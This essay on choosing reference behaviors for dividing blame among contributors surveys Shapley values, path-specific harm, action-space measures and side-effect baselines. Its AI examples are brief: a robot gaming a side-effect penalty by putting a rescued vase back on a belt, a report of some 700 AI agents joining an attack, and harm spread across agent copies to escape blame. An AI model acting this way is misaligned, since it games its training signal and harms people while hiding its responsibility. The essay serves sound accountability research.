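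Their bystander example shows how far the shares can move when everyone's actions stay the same. Four people arrive one after another at a crash with three victims, and each can help one victim. Only the first person helps, so at least one victim dies. If the other three would have refused whatever anyone else did, each gets a third of the blame. But if the fourth would have helped after seeing the third help, the third person's share rises to 2/3, because helping would have led to both remaining victims being saved, and the second and fourth get 1/6 each.

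We therefore need some way to choose which responses to include.

### Blocking the path through other people

Richens and colleagues make this choice by calculating path-specific harm. A path is a chain of causal links from an action to an outcome. The calculation has four steps.

1. Draw the links from the action to the person's outcome, including links through other people's choices.
2. Choose which links to block.
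3. Replace the action with its default. Let the change have its usual effects along the open links, but at a blocked link, let the next person respond as if the original action had still happened.
4. Compare the person's resulting utility with the actual utility, and count any increase as harm.

In the robbery, if we switch Alice's action to not robbing Bob but keep Eve's action the same, Eve still leaves him alone. He keeps his clubs, so Alice's harm is 1. If Eve instead responds to the switch, she robs him and Alice's harm is 0. Richens and colleagues call the first measure direct harm and the second total harm. Direct harm gives the same answer here as switching actions, but it measures the harm from one person's action, while a harm game divides a loss among several people.

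They test the method on two versions of the "preventing worse" problem. In the first, Bob has $2 and Alice steals $1. Eve was about to steal both dollars but gives up once someone else has robbed him. In the second, Eve has captured Bob and will torture him to death. Alice can't reach them, so she shoots Bob to give him a painless death. Bob's utility is 2 if nobody hurts him, 1 after Alice acts, and 0 if Eve carries out her plan.

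Richens and colleagues give both versions the same equations but say that Alice harmed Bob by stealing from him and did not harm him by shooting him. They therefore measure the theft by direct harm, which is 1, and the shooting by total harm, which is 0. Their reason is that Alice shot Bob because of what Eve would otherwise have done to him.

This explanation is convincing, but it relies on Alice's purpose, which the equations don't include. A thief could claim that she stole $1 to save Bob from losing $2, and we would have to decide whether to believe her before choosing which links to block. This illustrates why Beckers and colleagues want a principled way to choose paths.

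Switching policies captures part of the difference between the cases. Under the shared equations, Alice acts if and only if Eve is present. But Alice was already stalking Bob when she noticed Eve, so she would presumably have robbed him anyway. She would not have shot him without Eve's threat. In the table, the reference behavior is for Alice to do nothing to Bob and for Eve never to threaten him. Harm is 2 minus Bob's utility.

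| Case | What we switch | Value of Alice alone | Value of Eve alone | Value of both | Share of Alice | Share of Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Actions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Theft | Policies | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shooting | Policies | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1/2 | 3/2 |

Switching policies works better for the shooting because it blames Eve and gives Alice some credit. Eve's share is greater than the actual harm of 1 because her plan would have caused a harm of 2, half of which Alice prevented. But in the theft, switching policies clears Alice even though she still has Bob's dollar. Switching actions gets the theft right but blames Alice for the whole harm in the shooting. Alice's purpose is a sensible basis for choosing between the two methods.

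### The drowning soldier

When the other contributors could respond in more than one way, blocking only some of those responses can produce a rescue that could never have happened. In another example from Richens and colleagues, a soldier is drowning in a river and his officer has a duty to save him if he can. Two enemy snipers are watching. Sniper X will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and sniper Y will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and Y kills the soldier.

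The officer could not have saved the soldier, because X would have fired if the officer had tried. If we let both snipers respond to a rescue attempt, X kills the soldier. If we hold both snipers' actions fixed, Y kills him. He also dies if we hold only Y's action fixed. He survives only if we hold X's action fixed, so that X doesn't fire, and let Y respond, so that Y doesn't fire either.

Beckers and colleagues' definition allows this last combination, so Richens and colleagues argue that it wrongly counts the officer as harming the soldier. An investigator who can choose which responses to block could get the same result. A reasonable safeguard is to treat both snipers' responses the same way unless there is a stated reason not to.

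This case is also a problem for the harm game. The reference behavior here is that the officer attempts a rescue and neither sniper shoots, and the death counts as a harm of 1.

| What we switch | Share of officer | Share of sniper X | Share of sniper Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Policies | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

If we switch policies, Y gets no blame, even though Y fired the fatal shot. Y fires only when there is no rescue, and the soldier would then drown anyway, so Y's policy never adds to the harm. X would shoot during a rescue, so X's policy does add to the harm, and X gets half of the blame without firing. Switching actions at least blames Y, who fired.

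In both rows, the officer gets half of the blame for the death, even though he could not have prevented it. His duty was to save the soldier if he could, so a fairer reference policy is to attempt a rescue unless it is hopeless. If he stayed on the bank because he knew about X, he followed that policy and his share is 0. X then gets all of the blame for preventing the rescue, and Y still gets none. To blame Y alone, we would have to switch actions and count only deaths from gunfire as harm.

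### Assumptions about outsiders

So far, we have specified what each contributor outside the coalition does. Game theorists often make a general assumption about outsiders instead. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded cooperative game theory, valued a coalition by what it could guarantee for itself even if everyone else worked against it. Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens, who studied cross-border pollution, assumed that each outsider would separately do what was best for itself. A third possibility is that outsiders cooperate to prevent the harm.

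We can compare these assumptions using the two vehicles at the snowy junction, neither of which braked. In Mu and Najib's version, outsiders minimise the risk by braking. For the self-interested version, suppose each vehicle loses 10 in a crash and 2 from the delay if it brakes.

The first vehicle brakes whatever the second vehicle does. Braking cuts the crash probability from 1 to 0.2 if the second doesn't brake, and from 0.6 to 0.12 if it does. Both reductions are worth more than 2. The second vehicle, which has worse grip, brakes only if the first doesn't, when braking cuts the probability from 1 to 0.6, which is worth 4. If the first brakes, the second can cut the probability only from 0.2 to 0.12, which is worth 0.8.

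The table gives the probability of a crash when the vehicles in the coalition don't brake, as they didn't in reality, and those outside it respond in each of three ways.

| What outsiders do | Nobody in coalition | First vehicle only | Second vehicle only | Both | Share of first | Share of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the risk | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Serve their own interests | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
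| Maximise the risk | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Assuming that the other driver responds out of self-interest lowers both shares and raises the residual risk from 0.12 to 0.2, because the second vehicle doesn't brake when the first does. This assumption predicts selfish drivers' behavior well, but it is a poor reason to excuse them if the rules require both to brake. It also requires an estimate of how much each driver values time and safety.

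"Worst-case opposition" is ambiguous until we say whether the coalition is repeating its actual conduct or trying to prevent the harm. If it repeats its conduct while outsiders maximise the risk, neither vehicle ever brakes and there is nothing to divide. If it tries to prevent the harm while outsiders obstruct it, the first vehicle could have lowered the risk by 0.8 by braking alone, the second by 0.4, and both together by 0.88. The shares are again 0.64 and 0.24, but only because the worst thing an outsider could do was not brake, which is what both vehicles actually did.

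Asking what a coalition could prevent, whatever everyone else does, is useful for questions about power. Baier and colleagues call this forward responsibility, because it covers every way events could unfold, not just what happened. In the robbery, neither Alice nor Eve alone could have guaranteed that Bob kept his clubs, but together they could, so each gets half. Eve would get her half even if she had never thought of robbing him. Any honest passer-by who was able to rob him would also get a share, so this is a bad way to allocate blame afterwards.

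A compromise is to keep the record of what happened and make assumptions only about situations that never arose. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) does this for software. The players are the states a system can be in, such as "waiting for input", and each state leads to one of several next states. The analysis starts from a run that failed. Outside the coalition, states that the run reached repeat what they did, and the rest are assumed either to help avoid the failure ("optimistic") or to help cause it ("pessimistic").

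In the robbery, the run never reached the state where Alice has left Bob alone and Eve chooses whether to rob him. On the optimistic assumption, Eve leaves him alone too, so Alice's choice gets all of the responsibility. On the pessimistic assumption, Eve robs him, so Alice's choice and Eve's unreached choice get half each, and the two answers are the same as before. The researchers prove that on the optimistic assumption, only states in the failed run can be responsible, which makes it more suitable for blame. Optimistic shares are also easier to calculate. When the requirement is that the system never enters a bad state, the researchers report an efficient method for optimistic shares, whereas pessimistic shares belong to a class of counting problems with no known efficient method.

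### Short incidents and long-running interactions

Holding everyone's later actions fixed makes less sense the longer an interaction lasts. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) considers an AI system that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, and a clinician who can override them. A different recommendation might look good only because the clinician would have overridden it and so improved the outcome.

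Path-specific effects can't reliably separate the two over several steps. If we fix the AI's later recommendations, the clinician no longer responds to the recommendations that the AI would have made. The researchers instead compare three versions of events:

1. The AI makes the alternative recommendation, and everyone responds to it.
2. The AI makes its actual recommendation, and everything happens as it did.
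3. The AI makes all of its actual recommendations, but the clinician takes the later actions from version 1.

The difference in outcome between versions 3 and 2 is the part of the effect that passes through the clinician.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, apply this idea to a simulated patient whose treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. They attribute 0.374 of this, nearly half, to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and use the Shapley value to divide that part between the two. The other 0.446 comes from changes in the patient's condition. These figures depend on an assumption that the data alone can't confirm, about how chance events carry over to the imagined treatment.

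For a short incident, the best rule is usually to hold the other contributors' actions fixed. If they had no time to notice a change, switching policies would give the same shares. The main exception is when someone acted to prevent or provoke a response, as in the shooting and the staged rescue. That response should count if there is evidence of the purpose.

In a long-running interaction, switching policies is usually better than switching actions, because the contributors have time to adapt and their records show how. Suppose only A and B share the service, each should send 50 units, and today A sends 60 and B sends 50. If we switch actions, A gets all 10 units of blame for the overload. But suppose a month of logs shows that B always sends 110 units minus whatever A sends. If A had sent 50 today, B would have sent 60 and the overload would still have been 10, so switching policies gives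 each agent 5 units of blame. B's share is fair only if the logs include enough days when A's load changed to show how B responds. If A had sent 60 every day, the logs would show only that B sent 50.

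## References for AI agents that are never inactive

Each agent in the overloaded service could send nothing, and sending nothing did no harm. Many AI agents have no such option. A self-driving car on a motorway will travel thirty metres in the next second whether or not its software decides anything. A modeler can still give the car a null action, in which the software issues no command, but this is another action rather than the car's absence. Its effects depend on what the car's equipment does when no command arrives.

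### When no command comes

A car's steering and brakes need a rule for what to do when the software sends no command. They could repeat the last command, let the car coast, or stop it in its lane. Repeating the last command at the end of a bend takes the car off the road, and stopping in the fast lane risks a rear-end crash. An engineer chose one of these rules when designing the car, so an investigator who compares the car's behavior with "no command" is using that engineer's choice as the reference.

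The effect of a monitor's silence also depends on the system around it. Suppose a monitor checks another agent's bank transfers and wrongly approves one that does 10 units of harm. If transfers wait for approval, this one would not have gone through had the monitor stayed silent, so the monitor added 10. But if transfers go ahead unless the monitor objects, the harm would have happened anyway, so the monitor added nothing, even though it made the same mistake.

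In a pipeline of language-model agents, one agent often plans the work and the others carry it out, so the run fails without a planner. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compares several ways of intervening on such agents and uses the Shapley value to divide the change in success rate among them. Removing an agent lowered success in 91 percent of the combinations tested. In every system with central coordination, removing the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, lowered success the most, with values from −0.16 to −0.34. In two systems without a central coordinator, removing the coder had values of −0.62 and −0.64 on a set of programming problems.

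These figures help identify the agents a system can't run without, but they are much less useful for dividing blame. If a bad plan makes a run fail, and the run would also have failed with no plan, the planner added no harm compared with the null action. The more a system depends on an agent, the easier it is to excuse that agent's mistakes in this way.

### Counting the moves left to others

Road users always have to do something, since standing still can also endanger people. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces inactivity with the Move de Rigueur as the reference behavior. This is the default action that a norm assigns to an agent in a given situation.

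Their measure concerns how much room one agent leaves another. An agent's feasible moves are those it could make without a collision, given what everyone else does. The influence of agent i on agent j is

influence of i on j = (N_norm − N_actual) / N_norm,

where N_actual is the number of feasible moves that j really had, and N_norm is the number j would have had if i had made its prescribed move and the other agents had acted as they did. The full formula adds a tiny number to the denominator, to avoid dividing by zero, and keeps the result between −1 and 1.

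A value of 1 means i left j with no safe move, and George and colleagues hold i completely responsible for j's state. They call i "assertive" towards j if the value is positive and "courteous" if it is negative. An agent that makes its prescribed move always scores zero, like any contributor that matches its reference. Another formula measures how much freedom an agent has left. It divides the agent's number of feasible moves by the number it would have if everyone else made their prescribed moves, and caps the result at 1.

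The prescribed moves must cause no collisions when all the agents make them. In a harm game where H counts collisions, this means that H(r) is zero and there is no residual harm. This rules out telling everyone at a crossroads to keep driving, but it doesn't determine who should give way. George and colleagues mention norms that give priority to one road or the other, and both can be safe. The same was true of the quotas that added up to the service's capacity.

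### One move under three norms

The choice of norm can reverse the result. In one of their cases, two agents occupy a narrow lane on a grid, with agent 1 to the left of agent 2. Both move one cell to the right without colliding. The table compares these moves with three possible norms.

| Norm for both agents | Agent 2's moves if agent 1 obeys | Agent 2's actual moves | Influence of 1 on 2 | Agent 1's moves if agent 2 obeys | Agent 1's actual moves | Influence of 2 on 1 |
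|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 6 | 5 | 0.17 | 4 | 5 | −0.25 |
| One cell right | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Two cells right | 4 | 5 | −0.25 | 6 | 5 | 0.17 |

The same moves lead to different blame depending on the reference behavior. If the agents should have stayed where they were, agent 1 crowded agent 2, and agent 2 made room by moving away. If they should have moved two cells, agent 1 considerately hung back, and agent 2 was in the way.

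The influences differ in size because each is a proportion of the moves available under the norm. Losing one move out of four counts as a larger influence than losing one out of six, which seems reasonable. But the proportion treats gains and losses differently. Cutting an agent's options from 10 to 5 scores 0.5, while raising them from 5 to 10 scores −1. The count also gives every safe move the same weight, however unlikely the agent was to choose it.

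### Agents with momentum

On the grid, an agent can stop instantly, but a real car can't. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) gives agents speeds and treats each action as an acceleration that stays constant over a short period. It measures the area covered by all safe combinations of acceleration strength and direction, instead of counting moves. In the paper's opening example, a robot cuts across the path of a pedestrian, who slows down. If the norm is to keep the same speed and direction, the robot scores 0.3 because it removes 30 percent of the pedestrian's options, and the pedestrian scores −0.1 because slowing down gives the robot more room.

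Keeping the same speed and direction requires zero acceleration, so it is one version of the null action. Compared with this norm, braking can count as assertive when two agents are on crossing paths, because the agent that brakes may stay in the other's way for longer. In one such case, braking scored 0.1 and accelerating scored −0.2. The norm can also fail the joint safety requirement, because two cars on a collision course will crash if both keep going.

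George and colleagues accept that the right norm depends on the setting. Standing still to look at the shelves is acceptable in a supermarket aisle, but stopping a car in a high-speed lane is not. They also describe one pedestrian walking towards two others, and compare norms of stepping aside, walking straight on, and moving to the left. If the norm is to walk straight on, people who step aside are courteous. If the norm is to move left, a lone pedestrian who slows down without turning is courteous to one of the pair and assertive to the other.

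Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars, prescribes a "proper response" to each situation and holds a car responsible for a collision if it departed from that response. George and colleagues suggest using the proper response as the norm. A car would then score below zero if its departure gave others more room, which is an advantage over rules that treat every departure as a fault. They calculate the effect on each road user separately, so a car that brakes sharply for a child can be courteous to the child and assertive towards the driver behind.

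They also propose using the scores to divide repair costs. In one collision, agent 1 accelerates towards agent 2, which is slowing down ahead of it. Agent 1's own score for remaining freedom is 0.8, and agent 2's influence on it is 0.2. Agent 2's own score and agent 1's influence on it are both 0.5. If each vehicle needs repairs costing 10, agent 1 would pay 8 for its own repairs and 5 for agent 2's, a total of 13, and agent 2 would pay the remaining 7.

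But the scores do not always add up to 1. In another case, agents 1 and 3 both accelerate into agent 2, which is standing between them. Agent 2 has no safe move, so it scores zero for remaining freedom. Stopping only agent 1 would not have helped agent 2, because agent 3 would still have hit it, and stopping only agent 3 would not have helped either. All three therefore score zero, and nobody would pay for agent 2's repairs.

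### Measuring groups

*Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by switching several agents to their prescribed moves at once. A group's influence is the proportion of another agent's options that the group removed. In the collision above, agents 1 and 3 have no influence individually but complete influence together.

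The paper's main example has eight agents, a robot and seven pedestrians. The robot crashes into four of the pedestrians as it crosses their path. Switching one agent at a time to its reference behavior shows the robot restricting three pedestrians. Switching groups of agents shows that it helped restrict all seven.

To turn the group results into a ranking, the method first sets aside any agent that was courteous on its own. The top tier contains the smallest groups that restricted the affected agent. The method then switches everyone in that tier to their prescribed moves. The next tier contains the agents whose return to the norm would then free still more options.

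George and colleagues compare these tiers with rankings by Shapley value, which they calculate from the influence of every group. On a scale where 1 means the same order, agreement ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 across the eight agents. Rankings based on single switches agreed less well with the Shapley rankings, scoring between 0.22 and 1.00 in the six cases where the comparison was possible. The tiers may need fewer calculations, but they only give an order. George and colleagues suggest using Shapley values afterwards to divide penalties.

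They also simulated eight agents at a junction, with 250 cases for each of three kinds of movement. Single switches missed the largest number of assertive agents when everyone crossed aggressively, and missed fewer when the agents were far apart. The simulated agents didn't learn or react to one another, so it is unclear how often such group effects would arise in real traffic.

The more serious limitation for blame is that the norm is always "stay". This is a strange norm for someone on a pedestrian crossing, since they depart from it by walking across, which they are entitled to do. The earlier example with two agents in a lane shows that a different norm could classify assertive agents as courteous. Because the ranking excludes courteous agents, changing the norm could change which agents appear in it.

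Using proportions can also hide interactions. Suppose an agent has 3 feasible moves, would have 4 if either of two others obeyed the norm, and would have 6 if both did. Counted in moves, each separate effect is 1 and the joint effect is 3, so the effects interact. As proportions of the moves the agent would have had, the separate effects are 0.25 each and the joint effect is 0.5, so they look independent. To divide the loss, an investigator should apply the Shapley value to the number of moves lost.

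### Baselines for side effects

Researchers who train AI agents met the same problem when they tried to discourage side effects, which are changes that an agent's task doesn't require. To penalise these changes, a trainer has to compare the world with some baseline. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues examined possible baselines in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). Like the measure for traffic, their penalty counts lost options, because it depends on how much harder it has become to reach various states of the world. In one version, the reachability of a state is the highest probability of ever reaching it under any policy.

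One baseline is the starting state, which makes the agent responsible for everything that changes while it works, including changes made by other people. If someone eats a meal while a robot is cleaning the kitchen, the missing food counts against the robot, which then has a reason to stop people eating. The starting state is also a poor reference for dividing blame, because it assigns the agent harm that it had nothing to do with.

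Another baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. This leaves out other people's effects, but it can penalise good results. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The intact vase is a change from the world where the robot did nothing, so the robot can collect its reward and then reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

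The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing in the agent's current state. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe, so the robot gains nothing by putting it back.

That solves the problem for training, but it can produce odd results for blame. Suppose a self-driving car steers correctly round 20 bends and then hits a cyclist. Leaving the road at any of the bends would have done harm of 10, and so does the collision. If doing nothing means driving straight on, the car gets −10 for each bend and 10 for the cyclist, a total of −190. That is a large credit for an ordinary journey that ended in an injury. An investigator should compare the car with the null action only at the moment in dispute, if at all.

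Comparing an agent's behavior with the reference one moment at a time can miss delayed effects. If an agent deletes a backup on Monday and the disk fails on Wednesday, doing nothing on Wednesday would not have saved the data. The comparison has to start on Monday and follow the consequences to Wednesday.

### Five substitutes for one planner

Software agents rarely have an obvious prescribed move, so people who study them usually replace the agent with something else. Suppose an AI planner directs several helper programs as they move a customer's records to a new database. The planner's instructions cause some records to be lost, a harm of 60. The helpers carry out whatever plan they receive, and only the planner is replaced.

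| Reference for the planner | Harm under the reference | Harm the planner added |
|---|---|---|
| Null action: no plan, so the customer misses a deadline | 100 | −40 |
| Fallback: a standard script | 30 | 30 |
| Last year's model | 80 | −20 |
| A policy that follows the written procedure | 0 | 60 |
| A competent human planner | 10 | 50 |

The planner gets credit under two of these references and blame under the other three. Research on AI agents has used versions of most of them, and a single method can allow several. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), for example, an absent agent can do nothing, follow a frozen reference policy, or have its message withheld from later agents.

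#### Doing nothing or acting at random

In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) used the Shapley value to study agents trained by reward, and compared three ways of replacing an absent agent. The absent agent could do nothing, act at random, or copy the actions of a randomly chosen teammate. In one game, six agents gathered apples and earned about 450 units of reward as a team. The values for doing nothing differed from those for copying a teammate by 73.1 units on average, while the values for acting at random and copying a teammate differed by only 20.5.

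Heuillet and colleagues preferred doing nothing as the reference behavior, because agents that moved at random ran into the edge of the map or picked trees bare, after which the trees stopped producing. They also found some direct support for this choice in this game. One agent that wandered without picking apples had a value near zero, and deleting it from the map barely changed the team's reward.

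But an idle agent does little damage in that game and even leaves more apples to grow back. Doing nothing would look much less neutral if the agent were the only one that could keep a machine from overheating. Heuillet and colleagues also point out that their values average over many games and can't explain a single run, but disputes about blame are usually about a single run.

#### Fallback systems

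An advantage of using a fallback as the reference is that it already exists, so an investigator can run the standard script on the same records and see what happens, without having to imagine a better planner.

However, many fallbacks are suitable only for short periods. A car's emergency program may be able to pull over and stop but not finish the journey. Comparing the car with that program is reasonable for the seconds before a crash, but if the comparison covered a whole month, the car would get credit for every journey it completed.

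#### Earlier and weaker models

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, tested agents with four modules, for planning, reasoning, acting and reflecting on errors. By default, every module ran on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a small language model. They tested all 16 combinations of running each module on either Llama or a different model, and used the Shapley value to divide the change in performance among the modules.

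Most replacements, but not all, look good against a weak default. The 70-billion-parameter version of the same model raised the average reward on robot tasks from 8.85 to 45.06 percent. On ordering tickets, it lowered accuracy from 19.94 to 1.59 percent, and its acting module alone had a value of −0.275. A larger model can therefore receive blame when compared with a smaller one from the same family, so an older or weaker model is not always a lenient reference.

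Yang and colleagues also replaced the default with GPT-3.5 Turbo and ran the robot tasks again. The sizes of the values changed, but 92 percent of pairs of models kept the same order for reasoning, 86 percent for acting, 72 percent for planning and 58 percent for reflecting. Yang and colleagues report 85 percent overall, although the simple average of the four is 77 percent. Random rankings would agree on about half the pairs, so agreement for reflecting was only slightly better than chance. The results could still help someone choose a model for reasoning, but dividing a bill requires the sizes of the values as well as their order.

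In *Agents that Matter*, replacing agents with GPT-OSS-120B, a model that anyone can download, usually made little difference. The median absolute effect was 0.012, and 46 percent of the effects were positive. An orchestrator may therefore be indispensable to its system even though another model could do its job just as well. Removing the orchestrator measures how much the system needs that job done, so measuring how much depends on the model doing it requires replacing the model instead.

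In the same study, improving agents' instructions helped most for certain roles, such as the analytics and calendar agents in a set of office tasks. These were not always the agents whose removal did the most damage. Using better instructions as the reference can also identify another contributor to the harm. If they would have prevented it, the person who wrote the original instructions should also be a player in the game used to divide the blame.

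#### Corrected steps

An investigator can also keep the same agent and replace only one of its steps. Shah replaces the step with fresh draws from the agent. This works well for finding an unlucky choice, but like a reference based on past behavior, it doesn't assign blame for habitual mistakes.

*CausalFlow* (2026) instead uses a language model to propose several small corrections to a step, and reruns everything that follows. The step counts as responsible if at least one correction turns failure into success. This is closer to comparing the agent with a policy that follows the rules, as long as the corrections are things the agent should have done. But the language model has information about how the run failed, so it may propose a correction that could be justified only in hindsight.

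Trying more corrections also makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a step was harmless, but any rerun from that point has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding by luck. With ten corrections, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65, and a success makes the step look responsible. CausalFlow includes a validation stage that may catch some of these errors. An investigator could also rerun the original step ten times to see how often that succeeds.

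#### Competent humans

When an AI agent does a job that people used to do, a competent person is a natural reference. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles which aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without the vehicles, which adds a second reference in which the vehicles were never deployed.

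Both aims concern overall safety, so neither determines what a particular car should have done. Suppose careful human drivers would have had 10 crashes on certain journeys and self-driving cars had 5, including 4 that no careful human would have had. The cars did better overall, but in each of those 4 crashes, comparing the car with a careful human driver assigns the whole harm to the car. A regulator can therefore reasonably license the cars even though people injured in those crashes can reasonably claim compensation.

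A human reference also needs a stated amount of time and information. Suppose an AI agent checks 10,000 payments an hour and misses a fraudulent one. In that hour, a careful accountant might have time to check 200 of them, chosen at random, and would catch the fraud with probability 0.02. Compared with her, the agent is responsible for 2 percent of the loss. If she instead has time to check every payment, and would recognise the fraud when she saw it, the agent is responsible for the whole loss. The second reference suits an agent whose owner sold it as able to check everything.

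### One player or a thousand copies

An operator can run many copies of the same AI agent, so we also have to decide what counts as one contributor. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies, a harm occurs if at least 600 of them act in a certain way, and 700 do. The reference behavior is not to act that way. The 300 copies that matched the reference are assigned none of the harm. The other 700 are interchangeable, so each is assigned 1/700 of it. If we instead treat the copies' shared policy as one player, it is assigned the whole harm.

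As with the hundred fishermen, if we tested one copy at a time, we would blame nobody. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording and investigating what groups of AI agents do, calls this the "laundering problem", since someone could spread a harmful act across spare agents so that none appears to matter. To address this, it compares how much harm investigators could avert by suppressing all the agents at once with how much they could avert by suppressing one at a time. A figure near 1 means that no single agent was decisive and the combination produced the harm. *HANSARD* warns against treating the remainder as the individuals' share.

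How we count the copies affects other contributors' shares of the blame too. Suppose the harm also required an operator to give the copies access to a system, and her reference is to refuse. If the shared policy counts as one player, she and the policy were both necessary, so each gets half. If each copy counts as a player, she is equally likely to come after any number of acting copies from 0 to 700. She adds the harm only if at least 600 come before her. That happens in 101 of the 701 positions, so her share falls to about 14 percent.

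Counting copies separately can also work against her. If she and a single copy had been enough to cause the harm, her joining would complete it in 700 of the 701 possible positions, and she would get 99.9 percent of the blame. The developer could then argue that its 700 copies deserve almost no blame, although they all ran the policy it had trained.

A third possibility is to treat each company that uses the agent as a player. If one company ran 400 of the acting copies and another ran 300, neither group was large enough to cause the harm alone, so each company gets half the blame. Dividing the blame by copy would give them 57 and 43 percent.

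The best unit is usually the smallest thing that someone could have changed independently. A developer can't retrain one copy without changing the rest, so the shared policy should be one player when we assess the developer. Smaller units may make sense when we assess the operator, who can stop individual copies or give them different instructions. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses an intermediate approach, combining the values of cloned agents that have the same role.

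Copies of one agent also make a poor reference for one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined an attack that July. If the reference is what the majority did, all 700 match it and get no blame for joining. Drawing the reference at random from the whole group doesn't help much. If each agent that joined added 1 unit of harm, it would get about 0.42 units of blame, each of the 500 that stayed out would get −0.58, and the total blame would be zero. The reference has to come from outside the group, such as from the rules the agents were supposed to follow.

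### Which reference for which purpose

The table gives an order of preference for five purposes.

| Purpose | First choice | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the cost of an incident | A policy that follows the rules | An agreed fallback, then a competent human |
| Deciding whether to deploy an agent | Whatever would do the work instead | The best available alternative system |
| Finding what to repair | A corrected version of the agent's step | Better instructions, then another model |
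| Deciding whether to switch an agent off | The null action, as the equipment carries it out | A fallback that can take over safely |
| Licensing many copies of an agent | Competent humans, compared over all the work | The situation without the agent |

When people divide the cost of an incident, they need a reference that the agent's owner could have known about and tried to meet. The best reference is a rule that was in force at the time, provided that it specifies what to do and is safe when everyone follows it. If there was no such rule, an agreed fallback is better than the behavior of a competent human, because the parties have already accepted the fallback and an investigator can run it. If they never agreed on one, the behavior of a competent human with suitable time and information is a better reference than that of an earlier model, because the earlier model's faults don't excuse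 the new model's.

An earlier model is a good reference when an operator is deciding whether to upgrade, since keeping it is a real alternative. An engineer looking for a repair can worry less about fairness and rely more on hindsight, because nobody is penalized if a correction turns out to be unreasonable. Removing an agent altogether helps identify which parts of the system need a backup.

The null action is the first choice of reference only when someone is deciding whether to stop sending commands, because it is then one of the real options. It can also be the reference for dividing blame if the agent was free to stop and could do so safely. This is true of a program that posts advertisements, but not of a car in the fast lane, which is neither free to stop nor able to stop safely.

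## Testing whether a verdict depends on the reference

Even when everyone agrees on the purpose, more than one reference may suit it. The contract for the overloaded service contained both quotas and a standard substitute, and either could serve as the reference. Before arguing about which is right, an investigator should check whether the choice changes the result. If A is responsible for most of the harm under both, the parties only have to argue about the size of A's share.

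### Six steps

1. State the purpose. It may be compensation (who pays for the damage), discipline (who deserves a penalty), redesign (what to change in the agents) or prevention (which agents to remove or replace).
2. List every reference that someone could defend for that purpose, with the reason for each.
3. Calculate the shares under each reference, keeping the harm function and the actual conduct the same.
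4. Separate the findings that hold under every reference on the list from those that don't.
5. Report the residual harm under each reference, and say who is left to bear it.
6. Record who chose the references, when they chose them, and what they already knew about the event.

An operator who skipped the first step would have to list all four original references: absence, usual load, quota and the substitute. A's and B's shares would then each range from 0 to 30, and C's from −20 to 6.67. C never bears more than A or B, but which of A and B bears more depends on the reference. The operator can rule out charging C more than 6.67 but can't yet decide what to charge A or B.

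Stating the purpose shortens the list.

| Purpose | References on the list | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Residual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Quota, substitute | 20 to 30 | 0 to 10 | −20 to 0 | 0 or 20 |
| Discipline | Quota | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redesign | Usual load, quota | 0 to 30 | 0 to 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevention | Absence, substitute | 11.67 to 20 | 10 to 11.67 | −20 to 6.67 | 0 or 20 |

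For compensation, A owes at least 20 and B at most 10, whichever part of the contract applies. For redesign, an engineer could compare the agents with their usual loads to see what changed, or with their quotas to see which one needs a limit. The two comparisons give opposite answers about A and B, but C's share is zero in both, so the engineer can leave C alone. For prevention, C's share changes sign because removing C frees capacity, whereas replacing it with the stock program adds 20 units of load. The operator therefore has to decide what it would do with C's work before it can judge whether C is a problem.

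The residual harm matters because somebody still pays for it. Under the substitute, the operator collects 20 from A and 10 from B, which recovers the whole 30 if it pays no credits. If it pays C the credit of 20, it keeps only 10 and bears the other 20 itself. The investigator should say whether the figures were calculated with credits paid.

When people dispute the exact value of a reference, it helps to find the value at which the verdict changes. Suppose two versions of the agreement survive. The first gives A a quota of 30 and B a quota of 50, and the second gives them 38 and 42. A's share is 30 under the first version and 22 under the second, and A bears more than B unless its quota is at least 45. Both versions set A's quota below 45, so the operator can say that A bears more without deciding which version is genuine.

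A finding that holds under every reference on the list may not hold under others. If C turned out to have no right to use the service, its quota would be zero, and the shares under the quotas would be 20 for A, 0 for B and 10 for C, so C would bear more than B. A party who dislikes a finding can also try to undermine it by adding a far-fetched reference, so the list needs some standard for which references to include.

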